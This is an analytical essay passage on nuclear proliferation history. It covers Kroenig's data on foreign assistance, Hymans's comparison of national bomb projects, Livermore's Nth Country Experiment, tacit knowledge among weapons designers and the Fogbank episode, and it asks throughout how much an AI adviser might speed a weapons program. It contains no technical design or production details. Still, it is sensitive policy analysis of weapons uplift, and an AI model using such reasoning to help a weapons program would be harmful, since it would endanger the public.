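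Kroenig's figure of 4.4 is a ratio of hazards, which reflect both whether programs succeed and how quickly. Help that rescued a failing program would raise the hazard, as would help that sped up a sound one, and the figure can't separate the two. If every program were certain to finish eventually and its yearly chance of success never changed, multiplying that chance by 4.4 would cut the average wait to less than a quarter. Many programs never finish, so the figure doesn't mean that a program with help finishes in a quarter of the time.

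The figure also rests on very few successes. Of the nine countries that acquired weapons in the period, only Israel, China and Pakistan had received this kind of help. The result held when Kroenig removed any one of them, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. Nine of the twelve countries on his list of recipients had no weapon by 2000. He uses Egypt as a contrasting example of a country that failed for lack of a supplier, but his own list credits it with French assistance in 1980.

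The table compares the three successes with the Khan network's customers. The details come from Kroenig, except the account of how North Korea reached its first test, which comes from Montgomery.

| Recipient | Main help | First weapon |
|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet components for plants, and training, 1958 to 1960 | 1964 |
| Israel | French-built plants, a weapon design and training, from the late 1950s | 1967 |
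| Pakistan | Chinese material, plant technology and a weapon design, 1981 to 1986, with technicians on site | about 1990 |
| North Korea | Pakistani plant technology, from 1997 | 2006, by another route |
| Iran | Chinese and Pakistani plant technology, from the mid-1980s | none |
| Libya | Pakistani plant technology and a weapon design, from 1997 | none |

Israel is Kroenig's strongest example. In 1958 its nuclear program consisted of a commission and a small research reactor. France then built its large plants, trained its scientists in French facilities and let Israeli observers attend French weapon tests. Israel had a weapon by 1967. In Pakistan, according to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working. Dennis, by contrast, says Pakistan had to make sense of China's gift on its own. Both may be right, since Dennis is writing about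 the blueprints and the uranium and Kroenig about the plant.

Much of the disagreement between Kroenig and Montgomery comes from what each counts as help. Kroenig's successful recipients got people or training as well as plans, and in some cases finished plants or fissile material. Montgomery's recipients mostly got plans and equipment from a dealer who did not supply the skill to use them. The first kind of help directly shortens materials production and engineering, while plans alone leave most of that work to be done. Kroenig's data also leave out the two cases closest to receiving knowledge alone, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet Union does not count as a recipient because spying is not assistance from a supplier government.

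Some of the remaining disagreement is about which governments get help. Montgomery argues that those that seek it are often the least able to use it, which would make help look less effective than it is. Kroenig finds elsewhere that suppliers choose recipients for strategic reasons. If they favor governments that are serious about building a bomb, help will look more effective than it is. He tries to correct for such differences by matching recipients with non-recipients that are similar in wealth, industry, rivalries and other measures, which raises the estimated effect to more than 1,200 percent. But no data set records how determined or skilled a government's scientists were.

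Another of Kroenig's results bears more directly on knowledge. Countries above a fairly modest threshold of industrial capacity had roughly thirty times the hazard of similar countries below it, a much larger effect than that of any kind of outside help. Help in building ordinary research and power reactors, which usually includes training, did not raise the hazard and was associated with a lower one in some versions of the model.

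The best-supported reading is that outside help can make success much more likely when it includes plants, material or experienced people, and that written secrets alone help less. The Soviet Union gained the most from written secrets, saving perhaps two years, but it also had excellent physicists and a government willing to put 600,000 people to work.

### What a document cannot do

Montgomery extends his argument to new technologies, including AI, and expects their net effect on proliferation to be small, partly because governments will use the same tools to detect weapons programs. Whether this follows from his argument depends on how closely AI resembles a set of stolen plans.

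The plans had one advantage over an AI system trained on public material. They came from programs that had already succeeded, so they recorded what had worked, including results that governments kept secret. The AI lacks those results, and its answers may be wrong where the public record has gaps or errors. Soviet scientists spent time rechecking even accurate intelligence, and people relying on an AI would need to check its answers too. The case of Tamm's group shows how important it is to have someone who can catch mistakes.

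But a manual is no help when a machine breaks down in a way it does not cover. Soviet scientists could put questions to Fuchs, but only through a courier, and he could not see what was going wrong in a Soviet plant. With an AI system, a user can describe a failure, try the suggested fix and report back the same afternoon. Khan's customers had plans that did not explain the reasons for the original choices, and being able to discuss those reasons with an AI system might have spared them some of the wasted effort.

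Secrecy also limited how widely the Soviet program could use the intelligence it received. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues about it, so he presented it as hunches in meetings and seminars, and earned a reputation for extraordinary intuition. Some scientists assumed that another Soviet team was working on the same problem. A program with an AI adviser could let all its engineers consult the adviser directly and at the same time.

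The Chinese technicians in Pakistan may be a closer comparison to AI assistance than the blueprints, since they were there to deal with problems as they arose. But they could also see and touch the equipment, which an AI system can do only through its user or through instruments. The historical record can't show how much of a technician's help would remain under that restriction, though trials of AI assistance can measure it. If a good deal would remain, these cases understate what interactive help would do, and a program as capable as the Soviet one might save more than the two years usually credited to its spies.

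## Comparisons across national programs

Later nuclear weapons programs were on average much slower than the early ones, and most of them failed, even though most of the science behind the first bombs became public over the decades. American secrets had saved the Soviet Union perhaps two years, so the published science should have made later programs at least a little quicker.

### Seventeen projects

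The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), compares 17 "dedicated" projects, in which a country's top leaders decided to build the bomb rather than just look into it. He measures each project from that decision until the country first tested a bomb successfully, had working weapons without a test, or gave up. The durations in the table come from his chart.

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
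|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
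| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | undecided |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, six had ended without a weapon and Iran's was unresolved. He says the successful projects took an average of about seven years in the early group and about 17 in the later one, though the bars on his chart average 7.6 and 17.3.

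Disputes over dates make little difference to these averages. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967, which would cut Israel's time to nine years and the early average to 6.7. North Korea first tested in 2006, but Hymans counts that test as a failure and uses the second, in 2009. Using 2006 would lower the later average to 16.3. A bigger problem is that, of the later programs, only Pakistan's took close to the average of 17 years. South Africa's took five and North Korea's took 29.

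With so few cases, the pattern could be partly luck. If a project's date had no bearing on whether it succeeded, the chance that all six failures would be among the nine later projects would be about 1 percent (84 of the 8,008 ways to place six failures among the 16 settled projects). The evidence that later successes took longer is weaker. If the ten successful projects' durations were assigned at random, the three later projects would average 17.3 years or more in 8 of 120 possible assignments, or about 7 percent. Both figures make the pattern look a little stronger than it is, because anyone who divides the projects at 1970 already knows when the failures began.

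Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable". He started from a list by two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He removed Argentina, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. Reversing those three changes raises the 1 percent figure to about 2 percent, so his changes did not create the pattern.

### Why the slowdown is a puzzle

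If knowledge had been the bottleneck, programs should have finished sooner as it spread. Many experts expected this. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that in ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find it difficult to produce bombs. Two former employees of the US Atomic Energy Commission later wrote that any well-industrialized society with enough money, talent and determination could produce them in under three years.

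States that started later had more practical experience as well as more published information. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started when nuclear energy was a new field. Most of the states that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, and the two exceptions, Libya and North Korea, got one soon afterward.

Two arguments could still support the idea that knowledge was the bottleneck. One is that later programs lacked tacit knowledge, which stayed with the people who had it even as documents crossed borders. The other is that the later states were weaker in everything else and would have been even slower without the public record. Both are plausible, and the second seriously limits what the comparison can prove. But under either argument, explicit knowledge did not set the pace after 1970, since a program could have far more to read than the Manhattan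 Project did and still take 29 years.

A more ordinary explanation is that some programs had less money. Hymans points out in the 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that built the bomb had lower average incomes per head when they started than the states that failed. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because China and India were poor per head but enormous, and a government can concentrate a large country's engineers and factories on one project. Kroenig's measure of industrial capacity is probably a better guide to the resources a program could draw on.

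The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is harder to dismiss, because it took effect just when the slowdown began. States without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. Hymans replies that enforcement was weak until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown had begun. The IAEA and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large weapons project until they stumbled on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

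Even weak inspections might slow a program, though, by giving its government a reason to hide it. The Manhattan Project was secret but could still hire hundreds of thousands of workers. A government hiding a project from the rest of the world can't recruit on that scale, and fewer outsiders can tell it when its experts are wrong. So the treaty may have caused some of the bad management that Hymans thinks is the real explanation for the delays.

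### How leaders slow their own programs

Hymans argues that scientists and engineers work well when leaders give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Whether leaders do this depends largely on the kind of state they run, which Hymans describes in terms borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, institutions make it hard for a leader to overrule officials on technical questions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman faces no such barrier, and officials expect him to interfere. The strongman makes technical choices for political reasons and promotes flatterers, and committed professionals lose heart. A strongman who badly wants the bomb interferes more, which can slow the work.

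This makes organization the bottleneck, but in a different way from the early years of the Manhattan Project. The governments in Hymans's cases interfered with their programs after deciding to pursue them, while the US government lost time because it was slow to decide.

Yugoslavia's program lost experts in another way, through emigration. President Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, after India's test. Many Yugoslav scientists had trained in leading Western laboratories, which gave them the knowledge he needed but also opened up better careers elsewhere. Thousands of scientists, engineers and other specialists emigrated, including several key members of Tito's original nuclear team. Some of those who stayed worked against the project. According to Hymans, training abroad therefore did more to prevent a Yugoslav bomb than to produce one.

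### China under Nie Rongzhen

Hymans chose to study China because it looks like a counterexample to the theory. In the 1950s it was poor, isolated and under the personal rule of Mao Zedong. It still tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant," and he valued expertise over political reliability, which was unusual in Mao's China.

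Those three years may have decided whether China got the bomb at all in that period. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political upheaval in which the authorities sent many experts to do manual labor. On its original schedule, the bomb project would still have been a year short of its target when the upheaval began. Hymans thinks it would probably have remained unfinished ten years later, with its leading scientists working on pig farms, as he says happened to China's nuclear submarine project. In a country where political calm doesn't last long, saving time also makes a program more likely to succeed.

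China's project also had Soviet help, so Nie's management is not the only possible reason for its speed. Estimates of the project's length also differ. Hymans gives nine years, but *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, Mark Hibbs's 2013 review of Hymans's book, says China succeeded "after about half a decade", presumably counting from a later starting point. If the start of one of the best-studied projects can vary by about four years, differences of two or three years between countries mean very little.

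### Iraq's billion dollars

Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by ordering Iraqi scientists to build a nuclear weapon. Hymans says they worked on it enthusiastically because the attack had angered them. Over nearly a decade, Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars and made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called the program "a spectacular failure".

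In Hymans's account, Saddam's distrust gradually wore down the scientists' morale, and the worst damage came after May 1987, when his son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over. As Hibbs summarizes it, Kamel threw the administration into disorder, abruptly replaced the main production method and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel began a crash program to produce a single bomb within months. It made almost no progress before the war ended the whole effort.

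Groves and Kamel both set harsh deadlines, so deadlines alone can't have been the problem. Groves let the Chicago scientists choose their own design and kept several production methods going at once, while Kamel chose the method himself and gave up five years of work on the old one.

Hymans also uses the billion dollars to argue that Iraq did not fail for lack of money. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 1996 prices, so Iraq was trying to build a bomb for less than a tenth as much. Later programs didn't need to build every kind of plant at once, as the United States had, and some probably spent much less. Still, a billion dollars is better evidence that Iraq wasted money than that it had enough.

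The strongest criticism of the Iraqi case appears in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), which collects three reviews of the book and a reply from Hymans. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone until 1987 and that they still achieved little. Kampani blames the chief scientist's own authoritarian style, a shortage of skilled people and a weak industrial base. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

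Kampani's point about the first five years is weaker than it looks, since only three of the ten successful projects in Hymans's table finished in five years or less. China had no bomb after five years either. His question about the other weapons is harder to answer. If Saddam's interference ruined the nuclear project, it should have damaged the missile project too, unless nuclear work is unusually sensitive to interference. Nuclear work may be that sensitive, because it needs more specialists to work together for longer, but Hymans would need to compare technologies to show that. In his reply he agrees that such comparisons would help.

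The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also attributes the Iraqi and Libyan failures to politics and organization rather than technology, but she seems to think Iraq was closer to success. According to Fuldapocalypse Fiction's review of her book *Unclear Physics*, poor state structures hampered Iraq, while Libya had hardly any. Without the Gulf War or a similar disaster, Iraq could have had a bomb by the middle or late 1990s. Libya was still making no real progress when it gave up in 2003, and inspectors found much of the equipment it had bought still in packing crates.

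Hymans doubts that Iraq would have succeeded. He thinks Saddam had already lost faith in the project by 1990, citing his decision to invade Kuwait without waiting for a bomb and his later use of top nuclear workers as human shields inside their facilities. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would have taken around 15 years, about average for a later success. Expert advice could have shortened such a program, because it was making progress and kept running into problems. Advice would have helped Libya much less, because few people there could have acted on it.

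### Does good management explain the pattern?

The theory fits the fastest programs poorly. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, observes that the Soviet Union was ruled by a strongman and still ran the second-fastest project in history. The United States ran the fastest, but it scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough measure.

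Fuhrmann also lists ten states on the index with neopatrimonial tendencies: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. Excluding Iran, four of these nine states succeeded, compared with six of the other seven in Hymans's table. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. Fuhrmann's description of the Soviet Union would add it to the list, while Hymans would remove India because it inherited a strong civil service from British rule. Making both changes leaves the totals the same. On this crude test, the quality of a state's institutions predicts success less well than its project's start date.

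Hymans puts little weight on the index. In his reply, he says that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome, and that Maoist China swung between a faction that respected rules and one that didn't. He relies mainly on detailed case studies, weighing many kinds of evidence and the judgment of country specialists. He admits this method is hard for others to replicate.

Explaining a project's outcome by its management risks circular reasoning. Historians who know how a project ended will tend to find wise managers in the successes and meddlers in the failures. Kampani thinks there was more political interference in China's project than in Iraq's, and if the Chinese test had failed, Mao's interventions would look like the obvious reason. Nobody has an independent measure, which would require rating each project's management before its outcome was known.

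Hibbs accepts that the four case studies show good management matters, but he says the book tries to prove something "far more ambitious", a general theory of how efficiently weapons projects run. That distinction seems right. The cases make it believable that a leader can wreck a project, but one of the four is Argentina, which isn't among the 17 projects. Its president, Juan Perón, backed an Austrian physicist who wrongly announced in the early 1950s that he had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Perón had no good way to tell an expert from a fraud, and his support for this one lost him the country's real physicists.

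Kampani thinks this is the deeper problem. Political leaders are generalists and can't judge technical claims, so they need institutions that check experts' work. A program without them would also have trouble judging an AI system's advice. Whether AI could improve the management itself is a separate question.

### When technology stopped being the main barrier

Evidence on materials production supports a similar conclusion. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp (2014) examined the history of uranium enrichment in twenty countries and concluded that the basic technology had come within reach of nearly all states. Kemp, a physicist, also made the estimate of Pakistan's delays that Montgomery used in his argument about stolen plans. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, Kemp says his team studied 21 programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen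 nations. He says technology was once a barrier, but the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with what the work required.

Running a research and development program remained difficult. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He expects such institutions to stop only a small subset of future programs, while Hymans thinks bad management is normal in recent ones. They differ partly because they count different things. Kemp looks at whether states mastered one technology, and many that mastered it never wanted a weapon, while Hymans looks at whether states that wanted a weapon got one, which requires much more.

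If most states can now learn to make fissile material, their success no longer depends on technology, but building and running the plants may still be the slowest part of a weapons program. Kemp's findings therefore don't show that production has become quick. They do suggest that an AI system offering general technical knowledge would give most states something they could already acquire, and that the remaining states would find that knowledge hard to use.

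Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls Kemp's conclusion worth debating but doubts that one article will settle an argument American experts have had since 1945, over whether to restrict technology or work on governments' reasons for wanting a weapon. Kemp favors the second approach. His history supports the policy he recommends, which is a reason to read it carefully, but it draws on interviews and formerly secret American and British studies, which are better evidence than most of this field has.

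### The states that chose to stop

The most capable states are mostly missing from Hymans's table. In 1958 the National Planning Association, an American research group, predicted a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s, and John F. Kennedy warned that there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" by 1964, but there were only five. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dozens of technologically capable countries considered building an arsenal and very few did.

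Kemp cites Italy and Sweden as countries that developed enrichment technology and went no further. He thinks most such states were satisfied with knowing they could build a weapon if they needed one. Many had close economic and security ties to the United States that building a weapon would have put at risk, and by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty they legally committed themselves not to build one.

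Their absence could also explain the puzzle. Building a bomb may have become easier every decade for any given country, while the countries best able to build one lost interest. The remaining projects would then belong to states with weaker industries, fewer scientists or more enemies, and the average project could take longer even though the task was getting easier. The 17 durations are not enough to distinguish this explanation from Hymans's, and both probably contribute.

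It is also hard to tell a failed project from one that a state never seriously began. Hymans leaves out countries that only explored the idea, such as Nazi Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Taiwan. But he suspects that Singh and Way listed Yugoslavia as only exploring because its project never amounted to anything. If early projects were classified the same way, some failures from before 1970 are missing from the record. Counting his four examples as failures would change the early success rate from seven out of seven to seven out of ten, and the later one from three out of nine to three out of ten. A gap at least as large as the one between these new rates would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Few historians would call all four failed projects, and Popp and colleagues argue that a German bomb program never began. Still, the finding that early projects always succeeded and later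 ones often failed depends heavily on leaving such cases out.

Weak motivation could also have slowed the listed projects. Fuhrmann argues that Hymans dismisses this explanation too quickly, since the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war, and Brazil may have lost interest as its region became safer. Hymans answers that he chose only committed governments, and that mixed feelings among leaders did not always cause delay. In France, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided in December 1954 to build a bomb. Several of his successors tried to ignore the decision, but French scientists still tested a bomb in February 1960.

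Foreign governments ended some projects by force. War stopped Iraq's after nine years, and an Israeli air strike apparently stopped Syria's after six, so neither had as long as India took to succeed. Without those two, the chance that all the failures would fall among the later projects rises from 1 percent to 3.5 percent. Export controls, sanctions and sabotage probably slowed other programs too, but they grew over the same decades as the treaty and the shift toward poorer states, and seventeen cases are too few to separate their effects.

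The table is therefore little help in predicting how long a rich, well-run country would take today. Among the later projects, South Africa's is the closest match, and it took five years. Michael Chase, the third reviewer in the roundtable, thinks that if Hymans is right, the states most likely to succeed quickly are advanced American allies such as Japan and South Korea. In that case, their governments' reasons for holding back matter more than any technical delay. AI could shorten a project in such a country without making it more likely to begin.

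### Iran

Iran's is the only project that Hymans treated as unfinished. By his dating, it would be 41 years old in 2026, though Iran has long denied seeking a bomb. In 2013 he suspected that Iran's best scientists were reluctant to commit to the project, and he warned that bombing the country's nuclear plants would rally those scientists behind the government.

Military force has since been the main influence on Iran's timetable. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A second war began on February 28, 2026. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan 2026) described a preliminary peace deal in June, but American strikes were under way again in July. US intelligence analysts at that point saw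 the United States and Iran as stuck between peace and war (Asharq Al-Awsat 2026, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*).

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that by mid-November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and the fate of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade remained uncertain. Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that attempts to destroy the program or make Iran negotiate it away had not succeeded so far. While inspectors are shut out, nobody outside Iran can tell whether the bombing has set the program back by years or, as Hymans feared, given its scientists a reason to finish it.

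## Studies of design knowledge and hands-on skill

Comparing countries can't separate a shortage of skill from a shortage of money or good management. Researchers have also studied knowledge and skill more directly, with results that seem to conflict. In the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience took about three years to produce a weapon design that their laboratory called credible. But American weapons designers later told two sociologists that training a new designer took about ten years.

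### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to call whichever country came next the "Nth country". The Livermore laboratory started its experiment in the spring of 1964 to find out how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records with a commentary.

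Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular post at the laboratory. Their task was to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could read only unclassified publications, but they could use Livermore's computers and ask for unclassified technical help.

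The managers expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966 and held an imaginary test in April 1967, three years after the start. They worked part-time, for a total of three person-years.

The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, said the rule prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", from which the physicists could have learned whether they were on the right track. The isolation wasn't perfect, though, because the physicists later listed possible security leaks, some of them inside the laboratory.

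Livermore considered the experiment a success. Frank said so when he introduced the physicists' briefings to officials, and the State Department called the design "workable" in a notice. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, is more doubtful and considers it "unwarranted, if not actually misleading" to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and that the physicists were too confident, though the government has released only scraps of their critique. Wellerstein found no sign in the released summary that anyone other than the physicists expected the design to work as predicted.

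Frank's remarks to officials became public after Wellerstein wrote, and they make it somewhat more likely that the project succeeded. But Frank had edited the project's report, so he wasn't a neutral judge, and the State Department official was repeating what he had heard at a briefing. The released evidence is consistent with a design whose basic ideas were right but whose performance the physicists could not reliably predict.

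Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The physicists didn't build anything or make any fissile material, and they assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories and factories it needed. An appendix to their report lists fissile material as the main expense and estimates that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Running them for one year would have taken at least a hundred times as much labor as the whole design study.

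The physicists were also unusually able. All three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Livermore had chosen them partly for their ability to do independent research. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the job, Frank suggested they could not. But the three could have finished in less than three years. They worked part-time and had picked a problem that interested them over one they could have finished much sooner. The reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

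The physicists noted that wartime Los Alamos had more people, more experience and a stronger motive, but that they themselves knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of published science to read. By the 1960s, then, good graduates could get much of the necessary theoretical insight from a library. An AI system that explained the same theory would speed up a step that had already become easy.

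### What weapons designers know

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore for their 1995 article on tacit knowledge, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers said that even newcomers with the right physics background needed "five years to become useful" and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy for the same period. Dennis also gives ten years for training, but he writes that the country had only fifty such people even at the height of the Cold War. His figure is probably too low for the peak, since he cites MacKenzie and Spinardi's article, which gives eighty.

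Designers took ten years to develop good judgment. They used large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a weapon would perform. The codes were approximations, so designers compared their predictions with test explosions and adjusted the codes. Over many such comparisons, a designer learned which parts of a code to trust. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured result. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were meant to check the theory and the codes rather than to try out a particular weapon.

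One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". A single failed attempt doesn't prove that the knowledge can't be written down, but he had every reason to want the book to work. Senior designers taught younger ones by working beside them and severely criticizing their proposals. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test.

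The factories depended on judgment too. Parts inevitably picked up small scratches, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test every scratched part, so the factories asked the designers which scratches mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each type of weapon. MacKenzie quotes an insider who admitted that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and factory workers learned to fill the gaps in the documentation themselves.

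MacKenzie advises readers to take the designers' testimony "with a pinch of salt". Some of it came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing, whose case was stronger if only testing could keep their judgment sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi had their own reason to find the testimony convincing. In their newspaper essay they urged governments to pursue disarmament, which looks more permanent if the skills can disappear. Agreement between people with opposite politics is less reassuring than usual here, because the same claim supported both sides' arguments.

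### Could the world lose the ability?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known conclusion, drawn from the interviews and the history of how nuclear weapons spread, is that the weapons would be "uninvented" in an "important (though qualified) sense" if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors. The physics would still be in textbooks, but a government that wanted weapons again would have to reinvent much of the craft. They thought even a test ban could cause some knowledge to disappear.

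The theory predicts that in earlier programs, people without access to the original team would find the skills about as hard to recreate as they were to create, and that attempts to copy a weapon would produce something different. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb, and the British version turned out significantly different. Both countries also took longer than the Americans had, but they had to build an industry as well, so their schedules are weak evidence of how hard the design skills were to recreate.

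MacKenzie also reports that, as of the mid-1990s, every foreign program's first test seemed to have worked. This counts against a strong version of the theory, because if design had depended on skills that only experienced designers had, some of those tests should have failed. North Korea's first test, in 2006, is an exception if Hymans is right to call it a failure, but one failure doesn't change the pattern much.

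The United States has maintained its weapons without explosive tests since the 1990s. This is a partial trial of the prediction about a test ban, and the weapons have not been uninvented. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists, but senior managers told its author that the weapons' reliability still ultimately rests on expert judgment.

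But this was a mild test, because the government kept funding the laboratories and older designers were still there to teach. The new scientists also maintain weapons whose designs earlier scientists had tested. Even so, the laboratories worry about losing knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares what its staff know.

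Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives lost skill a smaller role. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. This is more convincing than an argument from skill alone, because a country that keeps its factories, budget and staff can usually relearn what it has forgotten, as the United States has had to do at least once.

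### The Fogbank affair

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The plant that made it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

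NNSA recognized the risk early and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would give the staff two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, they would practice in a small pilot plant and look for a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other programs. The agency also put off work on the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

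In March 2007 the staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

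The total was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 program to cost.

In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten how to make FOGBANK but conceded that the retirements had made the job harder. The Center argued separately that GAO had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

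The dates suggest that lost knowledge and bad management both contributed to the delay. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning, and it was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about two years after the new plant opened, so the relearning took roughly as long as planned. NNSA needed those two years because records and staff were missing, and it overran the deadline because the plant opened late. If the plant had opened on time, the warhead might well have been ready on schedule.

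Fogbank is also weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first appears, because staff in the 1980s could have written down at least some of what their successors needed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to record. Still, NNSA staff needed about two years of practice, even though the agency had made the material before and had a working weapons industry around it.

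The earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead went worse, running about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. GAO mainly blamed poor management, although restarting a run-down production complex and training technicians also added to the delay.

### Cheap theory and costly practice

The three physicists needed to produce a design that looked credible on paper, and by the 1960s published science had made that fairly easy. It helped the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed much less. They had to assure the armed forces that every weapon a factory produced would work and keep working for decades, and for that they depended on tests and years of practice.

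The reviewers' criticism of the Nth Country design can be read as support for MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the newcomers could do the calculations but didn't have the experience to know how far to trust them. Wellerstein thinks gaining confidence in the calculations has been the hardest part of weapons design since the Manhattan Project. Frank, who called the experiment a success, said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

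Neither study looked closely at the work that took most of the time and money in the Manhattan Project after 1942. The Nth Country physicists did not have to make any material, and the interviews were mainly about design. Dennis points out that the people who machined the parts and assembled the weapons also had tacit knowledge. The delays at Oak Ridge and with Fogbank both arose in factories.

Designers can do much of their learning while the factories are being built, but a factory can't produce reliably until its staff have learned to run it. A shortage of skill in materials production is therefore more likely to delay a program than the better-known shortage of designers. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI system can teach such skills.

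### Does a lack of skill stop a program?

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but does not stop it. The successful programs support the second claim. Nobody at Los Alamos had designed a nuclear weapon before, yet the laboratory tested one after 27 months. Six of the ten successful projects in Hymans's table took less than ten years, which is less time than American laboratories say they need to fully train one designer.

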